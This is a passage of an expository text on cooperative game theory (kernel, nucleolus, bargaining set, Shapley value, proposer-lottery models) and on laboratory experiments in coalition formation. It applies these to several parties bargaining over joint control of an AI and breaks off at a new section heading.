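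Anyone who thinks each pair should divide what it has in this way therefore has a good reason to accept the kernel. Someone who thinks the whole group's shares matter in their own right, for example because nobody should get less than a tenth, would reject converse consistency. A division can meet the condition for every pair and still leave one party with very little, as happened to A in the game worth 42.

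A ruling in the Talmud gives some independent support to the idea of building a division from pairs. Two people hold a garment; one claims all of it and the other claims half. The first receives three-quarters and the second one-quarter. The second has conceded half the garment, so only the other half is in dispute, and they split it equally.

The Talmud also divides an estate among three creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is worth 200, they receive 50, 75 and 75. This division is neither equal nor proportional to the claims, and some scholars thought it was a copying error. Aumann and Maschler showed in 1985 that every pair of creditors divides its combined share by the garment rule. For example, the creditors with claims of 100 and 200 together receive 125. The first claims only 100 of this, so he concedes 25 to the second. They split the remaining 100 equally, which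 gives them 50 and 75.

They also proved that for any estate and any claims, only one division satisfies every pair in this way. That division is the nucleolus of the game in which a group of creditors can secure whatever would be left after paying all the others in full. So people had apparently used the nucleolus to settle disputes long before anyone defined it. This is evidence that some people found its results fair, at least for claims on an estate, but it doesn't show that the holders of an AI would reach it by bargaining.

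### A prediction that its authors found frustrating

Davis and Maschler were unsure how well the kernel predicts what people do. To show its merits and weaknesses, their 1965 paper included an example where its prediction "seems frustrating", along with the opinions of other authors. In 1966, Maschler and Peleg wrote that the intuitive arguments for expecting players to choose the kernel over the rest of the bargaining set were "not too convincing", and that the kernel represents at most a very restrictive type of negotiation.

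The apex game gives one reason to doubt the kernel. Montero (1999), in *Noncooperative Bargaining in Apex Games and the Kernel*, calls it "somehow disappointing" that the kernel gives the strong player and a single weak partner half each. The strong player could replace its partner with any other weak player, while the partner would have to recruit all the others. But the surplus is calculated as if players outside the pair would join a new coalition for what they get now, which is nothing. Recruiting all three therefore seems to require no larger payoff to them than recruiting one.

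The same assumption does no harm in the three-person majority game, because A and B would each need only C and would have to give C the same share. It becomes a problem when one partner needs more outsiders than the other, since each outsider is likely to ask for a share.

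## Five parties with unequal votes: where the concepts disagree

Suppose five parties hold the AI. A has three votes, B, C, D and E have one each, and directing the AI takes four of the seven votes. The prize is again 1. A can win with any one of the other four, but these weak parties can win without A only if all four unite. Davis and Maschler used this game in 1965 to compare the solution concepts of the time, and theorists later named it the apex game. Each weak party has to choose between allying with the other three, any of whom might defect to A, and competing with them to be A's partner.

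The bargaining set, the kernel and the main simple solution give A anywhere from the same amount as a weak party to nine times as much.

### A and one weak partner

Suppose A and B form a pair and split the prize, with A getting x and B getting 1 − x, while C, D and E get nothing.

The kernel compares what each partner could gain without the other. A could join C, who now has nothing, and gain 1 − x. B could unite the weak parties and gain 1 − (1 − x) = x, since the other three also have nothing. The two gains are equal only at x = 1/2.

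In the bargaining set, A can object to B by offering C some amount y. A must keep more than x, so y can be anything below 1 − x. To answer, B must form a coalition of the weak parties, keep 1 − x and give C at least y. D and E have nothing now, so B can give them nothing. B can therefore answer if (1 − x) + y ≤ 1, or y ≤ x. If x is at least 1/2, every offer A can make meets this condition. If x is below 1/2, A can choose an offer between x and 1 − x, and B has no answer.

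B can object to A by uniting the weak parties and keeping more than 1 − x. The other three then share less than x, so at least one of them gets less than x/3. A can answer by matching that party's share while keeping x, which is possible if the share is at most 1 − x. So A always has an answer if x/3 ≤ 1 − x, that is, if x ≤ 3/4. Above 3/4, B can give C, D and E equal shares greater than 1 − x, which A can't match. The bargaining set therefore allows A any share from 1/2 to 3/4.

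The main simple solution sets a price p for A and a price q for each weak party, and every minimal winning coalition must cost exactly 1:

p + q = 1 and 4q = 1.

So q = 1/4 and p = 3/4. A coalition wins here exactly when the parties outside it lose, so the earlier proof applies and the five divisions built from these amounts form a stable set.

If the four weak parties unite without A, all three concepts give them 1/4 each.

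### All five together

The kernel always gives identical players identical shares, so let A receive a and each weak party w, with a + 4w = 1. A's best alternative without B is to join another weak party, for a gain of 1 − a − w. B's best alternative without A is to unite the weak parties, for a gain of 1 − 4w. These gains are equal when a = 3w, which gives A 3/7 and each weak party 1/7, in proportion to their votes. This is also the nucleolus.

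For the bargaining set, consider only divisions that treat the weak parties alike. If A objects to B, A can offer C anything below 1 − a, which equals 4w. To answer, B must now leave w each for itself, D and E, so it can pay C at most 1 − 3w. B can match every offer if 4w ≤ 1 − 3w, or w ≤ 1/7. (Objections in which A recruits more than one weak party are easier to answer.)

If B objects to A, B keeps more than w, so at least one of the other three gets less than (1 − w)/3. A can give that party up to 4w and still keep its own share. A can therefore always answer the objection if (1 − w)/3 ≤ 4w, which means w ≥ 1/13. Two weak parties can always answer each other by offering A the same terms. Each weak party therefore gets between 1/13 and 1/7, and A gets between 3/7 and 9/13.

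The Shapley value is what a player adds, on average, when the players arrive one at a time in random order. A adds 1 if it arrives second, third or fourth, because the players before it cannot win until it joins. It adds nothing if it arrives first, since it cannot win alone, or last, since the other four have already won. A's Shapley value is therefore 3/5, and the weak parties get 1/10 each.

| Concept | A's share with one weak partner | Four weak parties without A | All five together |
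|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1/2 | 1/4 each | A 3/7, others 1/7 each |
| Bargaining set | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 each | A 3/7 to 9/13, if the others get equal shares |
| Main simple solution | 3/4 | 1/4 each | No division |
| Shapley value | – | – | A 3/5, others 1/10 each |

### Which assumptions cause the gaps

The kernel and the main simple solution disagree about the pair because the kernel treats C, D and E as willing to join a coalition for nothing, while the main simple solution assigns each of them 1/4, whether or not they are in the winning coalition. If we use 1/4 in Serrano's outside-option formula for the kernel, A could get 3/4 by working with C, and B could get 1/4 after giving C, D and E 1/4 each. These outside options add up to 1, so the formula then gives A 3/4, the same as the main simple solution.

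The bargaining set allows a range because it accepts any answer to an objection, but most of this range depends on D and E joining B for nothing. If they each insisted on 1/4, B could match A's offer to C only up to x − 1/2. A can offer C up to 1 − x, so A would have a justified objection at every x below 3/4, leaving 3/4 as the only possible share for A. B needs both D and E to answer A's objection, so they have good reason to insist on a share. This makes 3/4 a more convincing share for A than 1/2.

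When all five parties work together, no weak party is left outside the coalition, and the kernel's division becomes proportional to votes. In the bargaining set, A can still get as much as 9/13. At that division, a weak party could gain 9/13 by uniting with the other three against A, while A could gain only 3/13 by leaving that party out. The division is outside the kernel because these gains are unequal, but it is in the bargaining set because A can always win over one of the four.

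A's Shapley value is higher than its 3/7 in the kernel because the Shapley value counts every order of arrival equally. A gets full credit for joining two or three weak parties, although it needs only one. The kernel uses only each party's best alternative.

Montero (2004), in *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index*, discusses a case that makes the Shapley value look odd as a measure of bargaining power. The parties have 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and six are needed to win. The same coalitions win as before, so this is still the apex game. If the requirement rises to eight, the first party gains a veto, yet its Shapley value falls from 3/5 to 11/20 because the party with three votes has also become more useful. The first party's nucleolus payoff rises, as expected, but it rises from 3/7 to 1. Anyone who thinks a veto holder still has to give its partners something may find this just as hard to accept.

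### Drawing lots for the right to propose

In 1953 John Nash proposed connecting solutions like these to explicit bargaining procedures. Montero did this for the apex game in the working paper that became *Non-cooperative bargaining in apex games and the kernel* (2002).

In Montero's model, a lottery selects one party, which proposes a coalition and a division of the prize among its members. The other members accept or reject in turn. If they all accept, the game ends and outsiders get nothing. If anyone rejects, the lottery selects a proposer again, and the delay makes the prize slightly less valuable. Montero looks for equilibria in which parties behave the same way in every round and the weak parties are equally likely to propose uniting without A.

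A party accepts an offer if it is worth at least what the party expects from another round. With very patient parties, this is their expected share before the lottery. Call these shares a for A and w for each weak party. A weak proposer can buy A's support for a, or the support of the other three weak parties for 3w. If A were much cheaper, every weak party would invite A, and A's expected share would rise close to 1. If A were more expensive, nobody would invite it, and unless A proposed very often its expected share would fall too low to justify the price. So the two options must cost the same:

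a = 3w.

The parties agree at once, so a + 4w = 1. Combined with a = 3w, this gives expected shares of 3/7 for A and 1/7 for each weak party, which are the kernel's shares for all five parties. The condition a = 3w is the same equation that made the surpluses of A and a weak party equal.

Montero compares a lottery that gives every party the same chance with one that gives each party a chance in proportion to its votes. The results for very patient parties are:

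| | Equal chances | Chances in proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A proposes | 1/5 | 3/7 |
| A's expected share before the lottery | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Chance that A is in the winning coalition | 4/5 | 4/7 |
| A's average share when it is in the winning coalition | 15/28 | 3/4 |
| A's share if A proposes | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| A's share if a weak partner proposes to A | 3/7 | 3/7 |

A proposes more than twice as often under the second lottery, but its expected payoff is no higher because the weak parties invite it less often, with probability 1/4 rather than the 3/4 under equal chances. The same is true of any lottery that treats the weak parties alike and gives A less than half the chances. For the five holders of the AI, giving A more chances to draft the instructions would therefore make A less likely to be among those in control.

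The kernel's division for the full group, including the expected share of 3/7, appears in this equilibrium only as an average over different coalitions. The five parties never all work together, so they never agree to that division. Similarly, in the three-person majority game with equal chances, each player expects 1/3, but the proposer keeps 2/3, gives a partner 1/3 and leaves the other player with nothing.

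The kernel's equal split for a pair gets much less support. With equal chances of proposing, A's average share in a pair is 15/28, close to 1/2, and it gets closer as the number of weak parties grows. With proportional chances, the average is 3/4, as in the main simple solution. But no pair agrees on either of these divisions, because A gets 6/7 or 3/7, depending on who proposes. Both shares are outside the bargaining set for a pair.

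The kernel and expected shares don't agree in every voting game. Suppose two large parties have three votes each, five small ones have one each, and six votes are needed. Proportional shares would give each large party 3/11. If every party has the same chance to propose, a large party proposes one time in seven, and small proposers don't invite it often enough to compensate. By Montero's analysis, each large party expects only 2/9.

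### A measure of power that reproduces itself

This failure comes from the choice of lottery. The chance to propose is a form of power, so it seems natural to set each party's chance by some measure of power. Montero (2006), in *Noncooperative foundations of the nucleolus in majority games*, calls a measure self-confirming if the parties' expected shares then equal that measure. The nucleolus is self-confirming, unlike the Shapley value.

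The proof uses the same kind of weights as the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. At the nucleolus of the apex game, the members of each minimal winning coalition receive 4/7 in total, so the coalition has an excess of 3/7, the largest of any coalition. If each pair that includes A has a weight of 1/4 and the coalition of four weak parties has a weight of 3/4, the weights of the coalitions that contain any given party add up to 1. Each party can therefore propose each of its coalitions with a probability equal to that coalition's weight.

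To see why the shares reproduce themselves, let xᵢ be party i's nucleolus share and X = 4/7 the cost of a winning coalition. Party i proposes with probability xᵢ, pays its partners X − xᵢ and keeps the rest. Because of the weights, the probability that somebody else invites i is X − xᵢ, and i then receives xᵢ. Its expected share is

xᵢ(1 − X + xᵢ) + (X − xᵢ)xᵢ = xᵢ.

If the Shapley value sets the chances of proposing, A proposes with probability 3/5. The weak parties never invite A because they would have to give it too large a share, and A's expected share is 9/17, about 0.53. If the parties used 9/17 as A's chance of proposing in a second bargain, with the remaining chances divided equally among the weak parties, A's expected share would be 27/59. That is less than half, so using it as A's chance in a third bargain would bring A's expected share to 3/7. The Shapley value equals A's expected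 share if A proposes with probability exactly 2/3, but the voting rule provides no basis for choosing that number.

Montero also interprets the nucleolus as a set of competitive prices. When each party's chance of proposing equals its share in the nucleolus, all five parties have a 4/7 chance of being in the winning coalition, so none is in greater demand than another at its current price.

The nucleolus is less convincing when it gives a party nothing. Suppose four parties have 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and five votes are needed to win. The party with 1 vote can turn a losing coalition of the two parties with 2 votes into a winning one, yet the nucleolus gives it 0 and the others 1/3 each. These shares are self-confirming only because a party with a share of 0 is never chosen to propose. If the lottery for proposer gave every party a chance, the party with 1 vote would have a positive expected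 share.

### Demands that don't depend on the coalition

Under other procedures, the final division doesn't depend on who proposes. In a model that Kalyan Chatterjee and colleagues published in 1993, the first party to reject an offer makes the next one. B can therefore reject A's offer and make a counteroffer, and A can do the same if B proposes first. A can't use the other weak parties to put pressure on B, so however many there are, patient partners split the prize equally, which is the kernel's division for a pair.

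Morelli (1998), in *Stable Demands and Bargaining Power in Majority Games*, changes one rule so that the party who rejects an offer still makes the next proposal but can't include the party whose offer it rejected. If B rejects A's offer, it must unite the weak parties and can expect only 1/4, whereas A can reject B's offer and turn to C. In the symmetric equilibrium that Morelli studies, A gets 3/4 whenever it is in the winning coalition and each weak member gets 1/4, whoever proposes first.

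Morelli's stable demand set gives the same numbers without a procedure. It assigns every party a demand, including those outside the winning coalition. As in the bargaining set, a coalition can object by offering its members more than they have now. An answer counts only if its members receive their original demands and anyone in both coalitions prefers the answer to the objection.

Suppose A demands 3/4 and each weak party demands 1/4, and A and B have formed a pair. If A tries to get more by offering C slightly less than 1/4, C can get the full 1/4 by joining the other weak parties. If B unites the weak parties to get more than 1/4, one of the others must get less than 1/4, and A can attract that party by offering it 1/4.

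An equal split between A and B fails this test. If every weak party demands 1/2, A can leave B and offer C slightly less than 1/2. The weak parties can't answer, because their four demands add up to 2. If C demands less, A can offer C more than its demand and still do better than with B. The weak parties can no longer unite while giving D and E nothing, because D and E have demands of their own.

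In *The demand bargaining set*, Morelli and Montero (2003) develop this idea into a concept that contains the core and lies inside Zhou's bargaining set. They prove that it gives a unique list of demands in any voting game where exactly one of two opposing sides always wins and votes can be assigned so that every minimal winning coalition has the same total. Each member of such a coalition receives a share in proportion to its votes. The apex game meets both conditions, so the concept predicts 3/4 for A and 1/4 for a weak partner. In the three-person majority game, any pair shares equally. Unlike the Davis–Maschler bargaining set, the concept doesn't include equal thirds for all three, because it excludes arrangements that some coalition could profitably leave.

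The demand bargaining set doesn't specify which winning coalition forms, so it can't determine expected shares by itself. Suppose that under Morelli's procedure each of the five parties is equally likely to propose first, and a weak proposer is equally likely to choose A or the other weak parties. A is then in the winning coalition with probability 3/5 and receives 3/4 when it is, so its expected share is 9/20. This is slightly more than the 3/7 it expects in Montero's model, but it would change if weak proposers chose A with a different probability. Montero's procedure, by contrast, gives the same expected share under many lotteries, but the final division depends on who proposes.

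Seemingly minor rules of a bargaining procedure can greatly affect the outcome. In a 1999 article, Morelli argued that parties who announce their demands one at a time also end up with proportional shares, whichever party goes first. Montero and Juan Vidal-Puga later published a counterexample. Their *A Violation of Monotonicity in a Noncooperative Setting* (2012) describes another bargaining game, in which a party with fewer votes can expect more than a party with more votes, although the rules otherwise treat the two alike.

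## What people and AI agents do in these games

Under the bargaining set and the kernel, two of three equal parties get half each if they form a pair, and all three get a third each if they stay together. The symmetric stable set contains only the even two-way splits. Experimenters test these predictions by giving small groups a prize and a voting rule and recording who agrees with whom.

In laboratory games, two players sometimes split the payoff equally and leave out the third, and sometimes all three take equal shares. But players also spend much of their time at unequal divisions, and details that make no difference in the theory can determine who is left out.

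### Three players and a triangle of offers

Tremewan and Vanberg (2016), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, let players change their agreements at any moment. Seventy-two people in Vienna played in anonymous groups of three. Each player saw a triangle of circles on a screen, each representing one way to divide 12 points. Players couldn't talk and could only propose a division by clicking on its circle. The computer paid out a division every second while at least two players had it selected. A game ended when the group had received 360 points, which took thirty seconds of agreement. Everyone played twenty games with changing partners. The experimenters then paid cash for one randomly chosen game, at 36 euros for the group's 360 points.

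| Division | Share of time, games 1–10 | Share of time, games 11–20 | Average duration, games 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 21% | 20% | 6.34 seconds |
| Equal pair | 21% | 31% | 2.01 seconds |
| Unequal pair | 25% | 35% | 1.55 seconds |
| Unequal three-way division | 33% | 14% | 1.40 seconds |

As players gained experience, they left somebody out more often. Two-player agreements took up 46 percent of the time in the first ten games and 66 percent in the last ten. Equal three-way splits stayed at a fifth of the time and lasted much longer than any other agreement. The evidence that they lasted longer is weaker than the averages suggest, because players mixed only within eight separate groups of nine. Equal three-way splits outlasted equal two-way splits in seven of those groups.

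The durations imply that players in a typical late game made about fifteen agreements in thirty seconds, and only about one of these split the total into equal thirds. Changing partners took only a click. Owners of an AI who had to renegotiate a contract each time would presumably change partners less often.

### What the excluded player offers

The changes closely resemble the circle of offers that follows from an empty core. An equal pair had a 48 percent chance of ending in any second. When it ended, the excluded player formed a new pair with one of the two partners 58 percent of the time, and in about half of these cases the partner who switched got more than half of the points.

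That player's gain often didn't last. Unequal pairs broke up about as fast as equal ones, and the most common next step was for the excluded player to team up with the poorer partner. This leaves the deserter with nothing, which is the punishment that makes the symmetric stable set "strong" in Vickrey's sense, but it didn't stop people from deserting.

In the last ten games, 87 percent of offers and 78 percent of acceptances gave the player who clicked at least as much per second as before. This fits the short-sighted behavior that Harsanyi criticized ordinary dominance for assuming, but a farsighted player would mostly have done the same in this game. Tremewan and Vanberg used the observed changes to estimate what a player could expect to earn over time from each two-way split, and found that taking the larger immediate payoff was nearly always best in the long run too. The exception was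 a player with 11 of the 12 points, who would have done slightly better with 10.

That estimate assumes that only the current division affects what happens next, and the players didn't quite behave that way. They were less likely to accept a tempting offer if their current partner had passed up tempting offers before. Each offer the partner had passed up lowered the chance of acceptance by about 7 percentage points, or 5 after allowing for the terms on offer. Some of this effect may come from people who rarely accept anything. After the experimenters allowed for such habits, the effect was 6 points in the early games and almost nothing in the later ones. The behavior of beginners therefore gives some support to farsighted theories in which expectations depend on history, but that of experienced players gives little.

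Only 45 percent of games ended with all three players holding at least a quarter of the total points, and in 15 percent one player finished with less than a twelfth. Rotating partnerships could have given each player a third of the points without anyone agreeing to equal thirds, if each pair had held power for a third of the game and shared equally.

Fairness and caution both seem to lead people to choose equal thirds, even though two players can immediately do better. In the working-paper version, Tremewan and Vanberg (2015) compared players' clicks with their answers to a personality questionnaire. People who scored as more agreeable clicked on equal thirds more often, and people who described themselves as unwilling to take risks put a larger share of their clicks on it. For a cautious player, equal thirds is a way to avoid being left out, and it was the division most likely to last.

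### Why a broad prediction is easy to confirm

The triangle had 91 circles. Any concept that allows many of them will often be right, even if the players click at random. A common correction is to take the percentage of observed outcomes a concept gets right and subtract the percentage of possible outcomes it allows, so a concept that allows every outcome scores zero.

For the last ten games, the correction gives these results:

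| Prediction | Circles allowed | Share of time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds only (Shapley value) | 1 of 91 | 20% | 19 |
| Equal pairs only (symmetric stable set) | 3 of 91 | 31% | 28 |
| Equal pairs or equal thirds (bargaining set and kernel) | 4 of 91 | 51% | 47 |
| Any pair, however it shares | 33 of 91 | 66% | 30 |
| Any division in some stable set | 91 of 91 | 100% | 0 |

Tremewan and Vanberg count only equal splits between two players as predictions of the bargaining set and the kernel, in line with the original requirement that no group inside a coalition could do better alone. The Davis–Maschler version also allows an equal three-way split, and it predicts best here. Its advantage is modest and comes partly from not having to predict whether two or three players will share. The split was equal in 47 percent of the cases where a pair formed and 59 percent of the cases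 where all three players shared.

A simpler explanation for the same successes is that people like to split things equally. Even if they knew no game theory, this habit would produce exactly the four divisions that the bargaining set and kernel allow. Experiments with three identical players cannot distinguish it from a balance of threats, because that requires players with different alternatives.

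Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core*, used such games at Waseda University in Tokyo. Three players bargained freely over who would join a coalition and how to share, and everyone in a coalition had to accept its terms. Some groups could use a public chat window, while others could only make, accept and reject offers. In one game, all three players together could secure 120, A and B 90, A and C 70, and B and C 50. This game has a core, which includes (65, 30, 25). If the three pairs could instead secure 100, 80 and 70 respectively, the core would be empty.

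They found that all three players were much more likely to stay together when a core existed, and that they then often agreed on a division in it. This supports the idea that an empty core breaks up full cooperation. Most of the remaining agreements were in the equal division core, a larger set that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1972. He assumed that a coalition will object only if all its members would gain by splitting its value equally. In the game above, the division (46, 34, 40) is not in the core, because A and B get 80 together and could secure 90. But it is in the equal division core, because an equal split of the 90 would give A only 45.

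In this game the core covers about 6 percent of all the ways to divide 120 among three players, and the equal division core covers about 46 percent. An agreement inside the core is therefore much stronger evidence for the core than an agreement inside the equal division core is for that larger set. The kernel allows just one three-way division, (60, 40, 20), but Shinoda and Funaki compared the agreements with the two larger sets.

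Some agreements fell outside even the equal division core because players mostly overlooked what B and C, the weakest pair, could do together. At (80, 20, 20), for example, B and C could leave and take 25 each. A strong party may therefore get more than the theory allows because the weak ones don't notice their alternative.

The same caution about size applies to older comparisons of the bargaining set with the kernel. *Coalition Formation by Sophisticated Players* reports on four-person games with knowledgeable players who were keen to earn as much as possible. The Davis–Maschler bargaining set described their payoffs more accurately than the kernel, Selten's theory of equal shares, or the competitive bargaining set. The competitive bargaining set is another subset of the bargaining set, and Horowitz and Rapoport also tested it in games with four and five players in *Test of the Kernel and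 Two Bargaining Set Models*. But because the kernel lies inside the bargaining set, no division can be closer to the kernel than to the bargaining set, so the kernel can at best tie in a comparison that doesn't correct for size.

The result against equal shares is harder to dismiss. Sophisticated players chose a wider range of coalitions and shared less equally than naive players, and the differences grew as the games became more complex. So some of the equal splitting in these experiments may come from people who haven't worked out what else they could demand.

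All the concepts explain behavior less well when there are more players. In *Coalition Formation in a Five-Person Market Game*, 11 groups of five students each played six games in which several coalitions could form at the same time. Different groups behaved alike in the same game, but none of the four leading solution concepts fully explained their behavior.

### Has anyone seen a discriminatory standard?

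The Vienna games show little sign that players followed a discriminatory standard, which would keep one player's share fixed while the other two varied. If the standard guaranteed C 2 of the 12 points, most of the divisions it allows would be unequal three-way splits, but these took up only 14 percent of the time in the later games and were the quickest to break up. If it gave C nothing, the other two players would stay paired and sometimes change how they split the points. About a quarter of the changes from an equal pair were of this kind, but more than half brought in the outsider.

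This is weak evidence against discriminatory standards in general. Games lasted no more than a minute, and players then met new partners. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind the established order of a society, which hardly has time to develop there.

A shared identity can help determine who is excluded. Tremewan (2010), in *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, sorted people into groups by their taste in paintings and had them divide a prize by majority vote. When two players came from one group and the third from the other, the third player earned significantly less, largely because the other two more often split the prize between themselves. Tremewan suggests that the players may have cared more about members of their own group, or that the grouping may just have made one pair the obvious choice.

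The second explanation should worry a minority owner of an AI more, because it doesn't require any ill will. If two founders share a country, a language or an investor, each may expect the other to be the natural partner. This grouping affects which equal pair forms but doesn't guarantee the outsider a fixed amount, so the result is not quite a discriminatory stable set.

### Pairs that throw part of the prize away

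In the Vienna games so far, two players could secure as much as three. Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021), in *Equal division among the few*, made exclusion wasteful by letting three players together secure 300 points but any two only 260. The core is still empty in this game.

The computer picked a player at random to make a proposal. The proposer chose whether to share with one or both of the other players and named the shares. The proposal passed only if everyone included accepted it. If anyone refused, a player who hadn't yet proposed in that round made the next proposal. The experiment had 12 sets of nine people, and each person played 20 rounds in changing groups of three, for 720 plays.

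Pairs formed in 78 percent of plays, which left 40 points unclaimed each time. This is inconsistent with the ordinary stable set, where all the points are distributed. In its symmetric version, two players get equal shares and the third gets between 0 and 40. For instance, all three players do better at (140, 140, 20) than at (130, 130, 0). The bargaining set and kernel are consistent with the result, but only because they take whatever coalition forms as given.

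Funaki and colleagues reconcile the stable set with the results by assuming that negotiating with a third person has a cost. If this cost uses up the extra 40 points, the three players can no longer improve on an equal split between two of them. However, they didn't measure the cost separately.

Three-way offers may fail more often than offers to form a pair partly because they need two acceptances instead of one. Players refused 22 percent of opening offers to form a pair. If each of two players refused a three-way offer with that probability, independently of the other, 39 percent of three-way offers would fail. The actual figure was 38 percent, so including a third player may add little difficulty beyond the need for a second acceptance.

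A second version of the experiment gave each player 100 extra points regardless of the outcome. A pair now shared 460, the outsider kept 100, and all three together shared 600. The gains from each coalition did not change, and each player's share under every concept rose by 100. Yet pairs now formed in 95 percent of plays, and players refused 65 percent of opening three-way offers. Funaki and colleagues suggest that people felt less guilty about leaving someone with 100 points than with nothing.

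If they are right, a consolation payment can make exclusion more likely. An agreement guaranteeing every owner of an AI some minimum use of it would protect the excluded owner, but it might also make it easier for the other two to take everything else.

Equal shares were the most common division in both versions, and the gap between two partners' shares shrank as the players gained experience. These proposers kept far less than the two-thirds that a proposer gets in the usual equilibrium. The rules gave them less power than the standard model does, because one of the other two players made the next offer after a refusal. A norm of equal sharing probably also reduced what they kept.

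### The largest contributor gets left out

Suppose three companies contribute 4, 3 and 2 units to a joint project, and any group with at least 5 units can take the prize. Any two companies have enough, so this is the three-person majority game again. The bargaining set, the kernel and the symmetric stable set therefore treat the three companies alike.

In *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, Cantiani, van Beest and Erle (2025) had 482 online groups play a three-player coalition game, presented as a story about transport companies sharing a truck. The prize was 9,000 game euros, and players received 28 pence in real money for each thousand they won. In each round, all three players proposed a coalition and a division at the same time, saw one another's offers, and chose one. The game ended if everyone in a proposed coalition chose the same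 offer.

Across their two experiments, the results were:

| Coalition | Share of groups | Average division of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 units | 51% | 5,080 and 3,920 |
| 4 and 2 units | 22% | 5,140 and 3,860 |
| 4 and 3 units | 9% | 4,970 and 4,030 |
| All three | 18% | 3,430, 3,000 and 2,570 |

The largest company was in the winning coalition half the time, and the smallest 91 percent of the time. The largest company earned an average of about 2,200, counting the games in which it got nothing, compared with 3,470 for the middle one and 3,330 for the smallest.

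Within a pair, the larger partner got more than half the prize but less than a share proportional to its units. The three-way averages seem to combine two norms, equal division and proportional division. The middle company got almost exactly 3,000 every time, which is its share under both. The other averages, and the spread around them, are about what we would see if slightly more than half of the groups shared equally and the rest divided the prize 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000.

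Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, found the same disadvantage for the strongest player in a psychology laboratory and on two online platforms. They explain it by the belief that people should get back in proportion to what they put in. Strong players claim more, which leaves less for their partners. Weak players also expect these larger claims and so turn to each other from the start.

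This makes the problem hard for the strong player to solve alone. Cantiani and colleagues advised some of the largest companies to consider the others' point of view and the rest to focus on their own. In the first experiment, 48 percent of the first group opened by proposing a coalition of all three, compared with 28 percent of the second. The first group also asked for less, but wasn't included more often. By the time they made a generous offer, the other two companies were often already bidding for each other.

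If one owner of the AI supplied most of the computing power but has no more voting power than the others, the experiments suggest that it is at greater risk of exclusion, especially if it emphasizes how much it contributed. None of the solution concepts predicts this greater risk, because they depend only on what each coalition can secure.

Strength can also hurt a player when the partners settle the final shares only after forming a coalition. *Too Big to Prevail* predicts that others will avoid a player who is strong enough to reopen the deal, and reports an experiment that confirmed this. This would apply to a jointly held AI if two parties took control of it before working out what to use it for.

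### Talking, taking turns and ratifying

The earliest experiments had almost no rules. In 1954 Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering let people bargain face to face under majority rule. According to Tremewan and Vanberg, one lesson of such experiments was that talkative and aggressive people did better, which makes it hard to test a theory based only on votes and payoffs.

From the early 1970s, experimenters used a computer program named *Coalitions*, so players could not see or hear one another. Players sent messages in a fixed order using a small vocabulary, and everyone in a coalition had to accept the terms and then ratify them. Learning the program took several hours of training. Using this program, Rapoport and Kahan found support for the Davis–Maschler bargaining set in three-person games in 1976, while Horowitz found support for the core in a different class of games in 1977. Ratification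 may have favoured the bargaining set, because it gave a threatened partner time to answer an objection before the coalition broke up.

Making the last agreement the default for the next round changes the theoretical prediction a great deal but seems to change behaviour less. Battaglini and Palfrey tested Kalandrakis's procedure, which uses this rule, in 2012. According to Tremewan and Vanberg, most agreements were equal or nearly equal splits, either between two players or among all three. Two-way splits were more common, but three-way splits lasted longest, and groups tended to move from one pair to another. Kalandrakis's equilibrium, in which each new proposer takes everything, did not appear.

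The Vienna players had no lasting default and no order of turns, yet they produced much the same pattern. They formed pairs about two-thirds of the time, close to what other experimenters had found in one-off games with formal proposals and votes. Tremewan and Vanberg had thought free bargaining might lead to more equal results, as it does between two people. Since it didn't, they suggest that majority rule itself makes unequal outcomes more likely. This remains a conjecture because they had no comparison group in which agreements had to be unanimous.

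The number of people who must agree to a three-way deal may matter more than who speaks first. In the Vienna experiment, two players could impose an equal three-way split without the other's consent, and all three shared 34 percent of the time. Cantiani and colleagues required all three to choose the same offer, and 18 percent of their groups shared three ways. Funaki and colleagues also required everyone's consent, and the figure was just over 21 percent in their first version and 5 percent in their second. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it makes sense. If all three owners of an AI must sign an equal split, while any two can sign a deal without the third, the rules favour two-way deals.

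Shinoda and Funaki defend the stricter rule, arguing that a deal among three isn't stable if one of them never accepted it. This is a fair objection to calling every equal division in Vienna a three-party agreement, because in some of them two players may have chosen to be fair to a third.

### Players that are programs

The players in these experiments were people, mostly students and online volunteers. John Nash's *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (2008) reports an early simulation with artificial players. To model cooperation through acts of acceptance, Nash had robot players form a coalition by letting one of them act for the others. As Shinoda and Funaki describe the procedure, the players first vote for one another until one of them becomes the final agent. That player then decides how to share the prize, and the others cannot refuse.

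Nash's robots formed the coalition of all three. Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012) then tried the method with people in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*. The people played repeatedly, with players of different strengths, and according to Shinoda and Funaki they too usually cooperated as a full group.

People who hand the whole prize to someone who could keep it have some protection when the game is repeated, because they can vote for a different agent next time. Three owners who gave one of them the only key to an AI might not get another chance to choose. Repetition also makes the result hard to predict. Nash and colleagues argued that any division could be an equilibrium of their repeated game, so they took their predictions from cooperative game theory instead.

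We can't infer from the success of Nash's robots how a modern AI agent would bargain for its owner, because the robots were not language models. Some of the human results should carry over because they follow from the rules. For example, an offer that needs two acceptances has more chances to fail than an offer that needs one, whoever the players are. Other results seem to depend on guilt, a shared taste in paintings, or beliefs about what a large contributor deserves. Language models learn from human writing and might behave similarly. But an owner could instruct its agent to get as much as possible, and the agent might then share less equally, as the sophisticated players did.

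Owners could find out by having their agents play a game before relying on them, but they would need to choose the game carefully. An equal split among three equal agents would fit the kernel, the bargaining set and a simple habit of equal sharing. Even in the five-party game, an equal split between the strong party and a weak partner could come from habit as easily as from the kernel. A better test is the earlier three-party game in which B and C can secure only 0.8 without A. If A and B form a pair there, the bargaining set and the kernel both give A 0.6, while equal sharing gives A 0.5.

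## When control is not like money, and when it brings power

The players in these experiments divided points, which they could split in many ways, and having more points gave a player no extra votes. The theories so far have mostly made the same two assumptions, but both can fail for control over an AI. Two parties may have to agree on a single set of instructions that suits one of them better, with no way to even out the difference. And a party that controls more of the AI may be able to use it to take more control.

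### One programme for each pair

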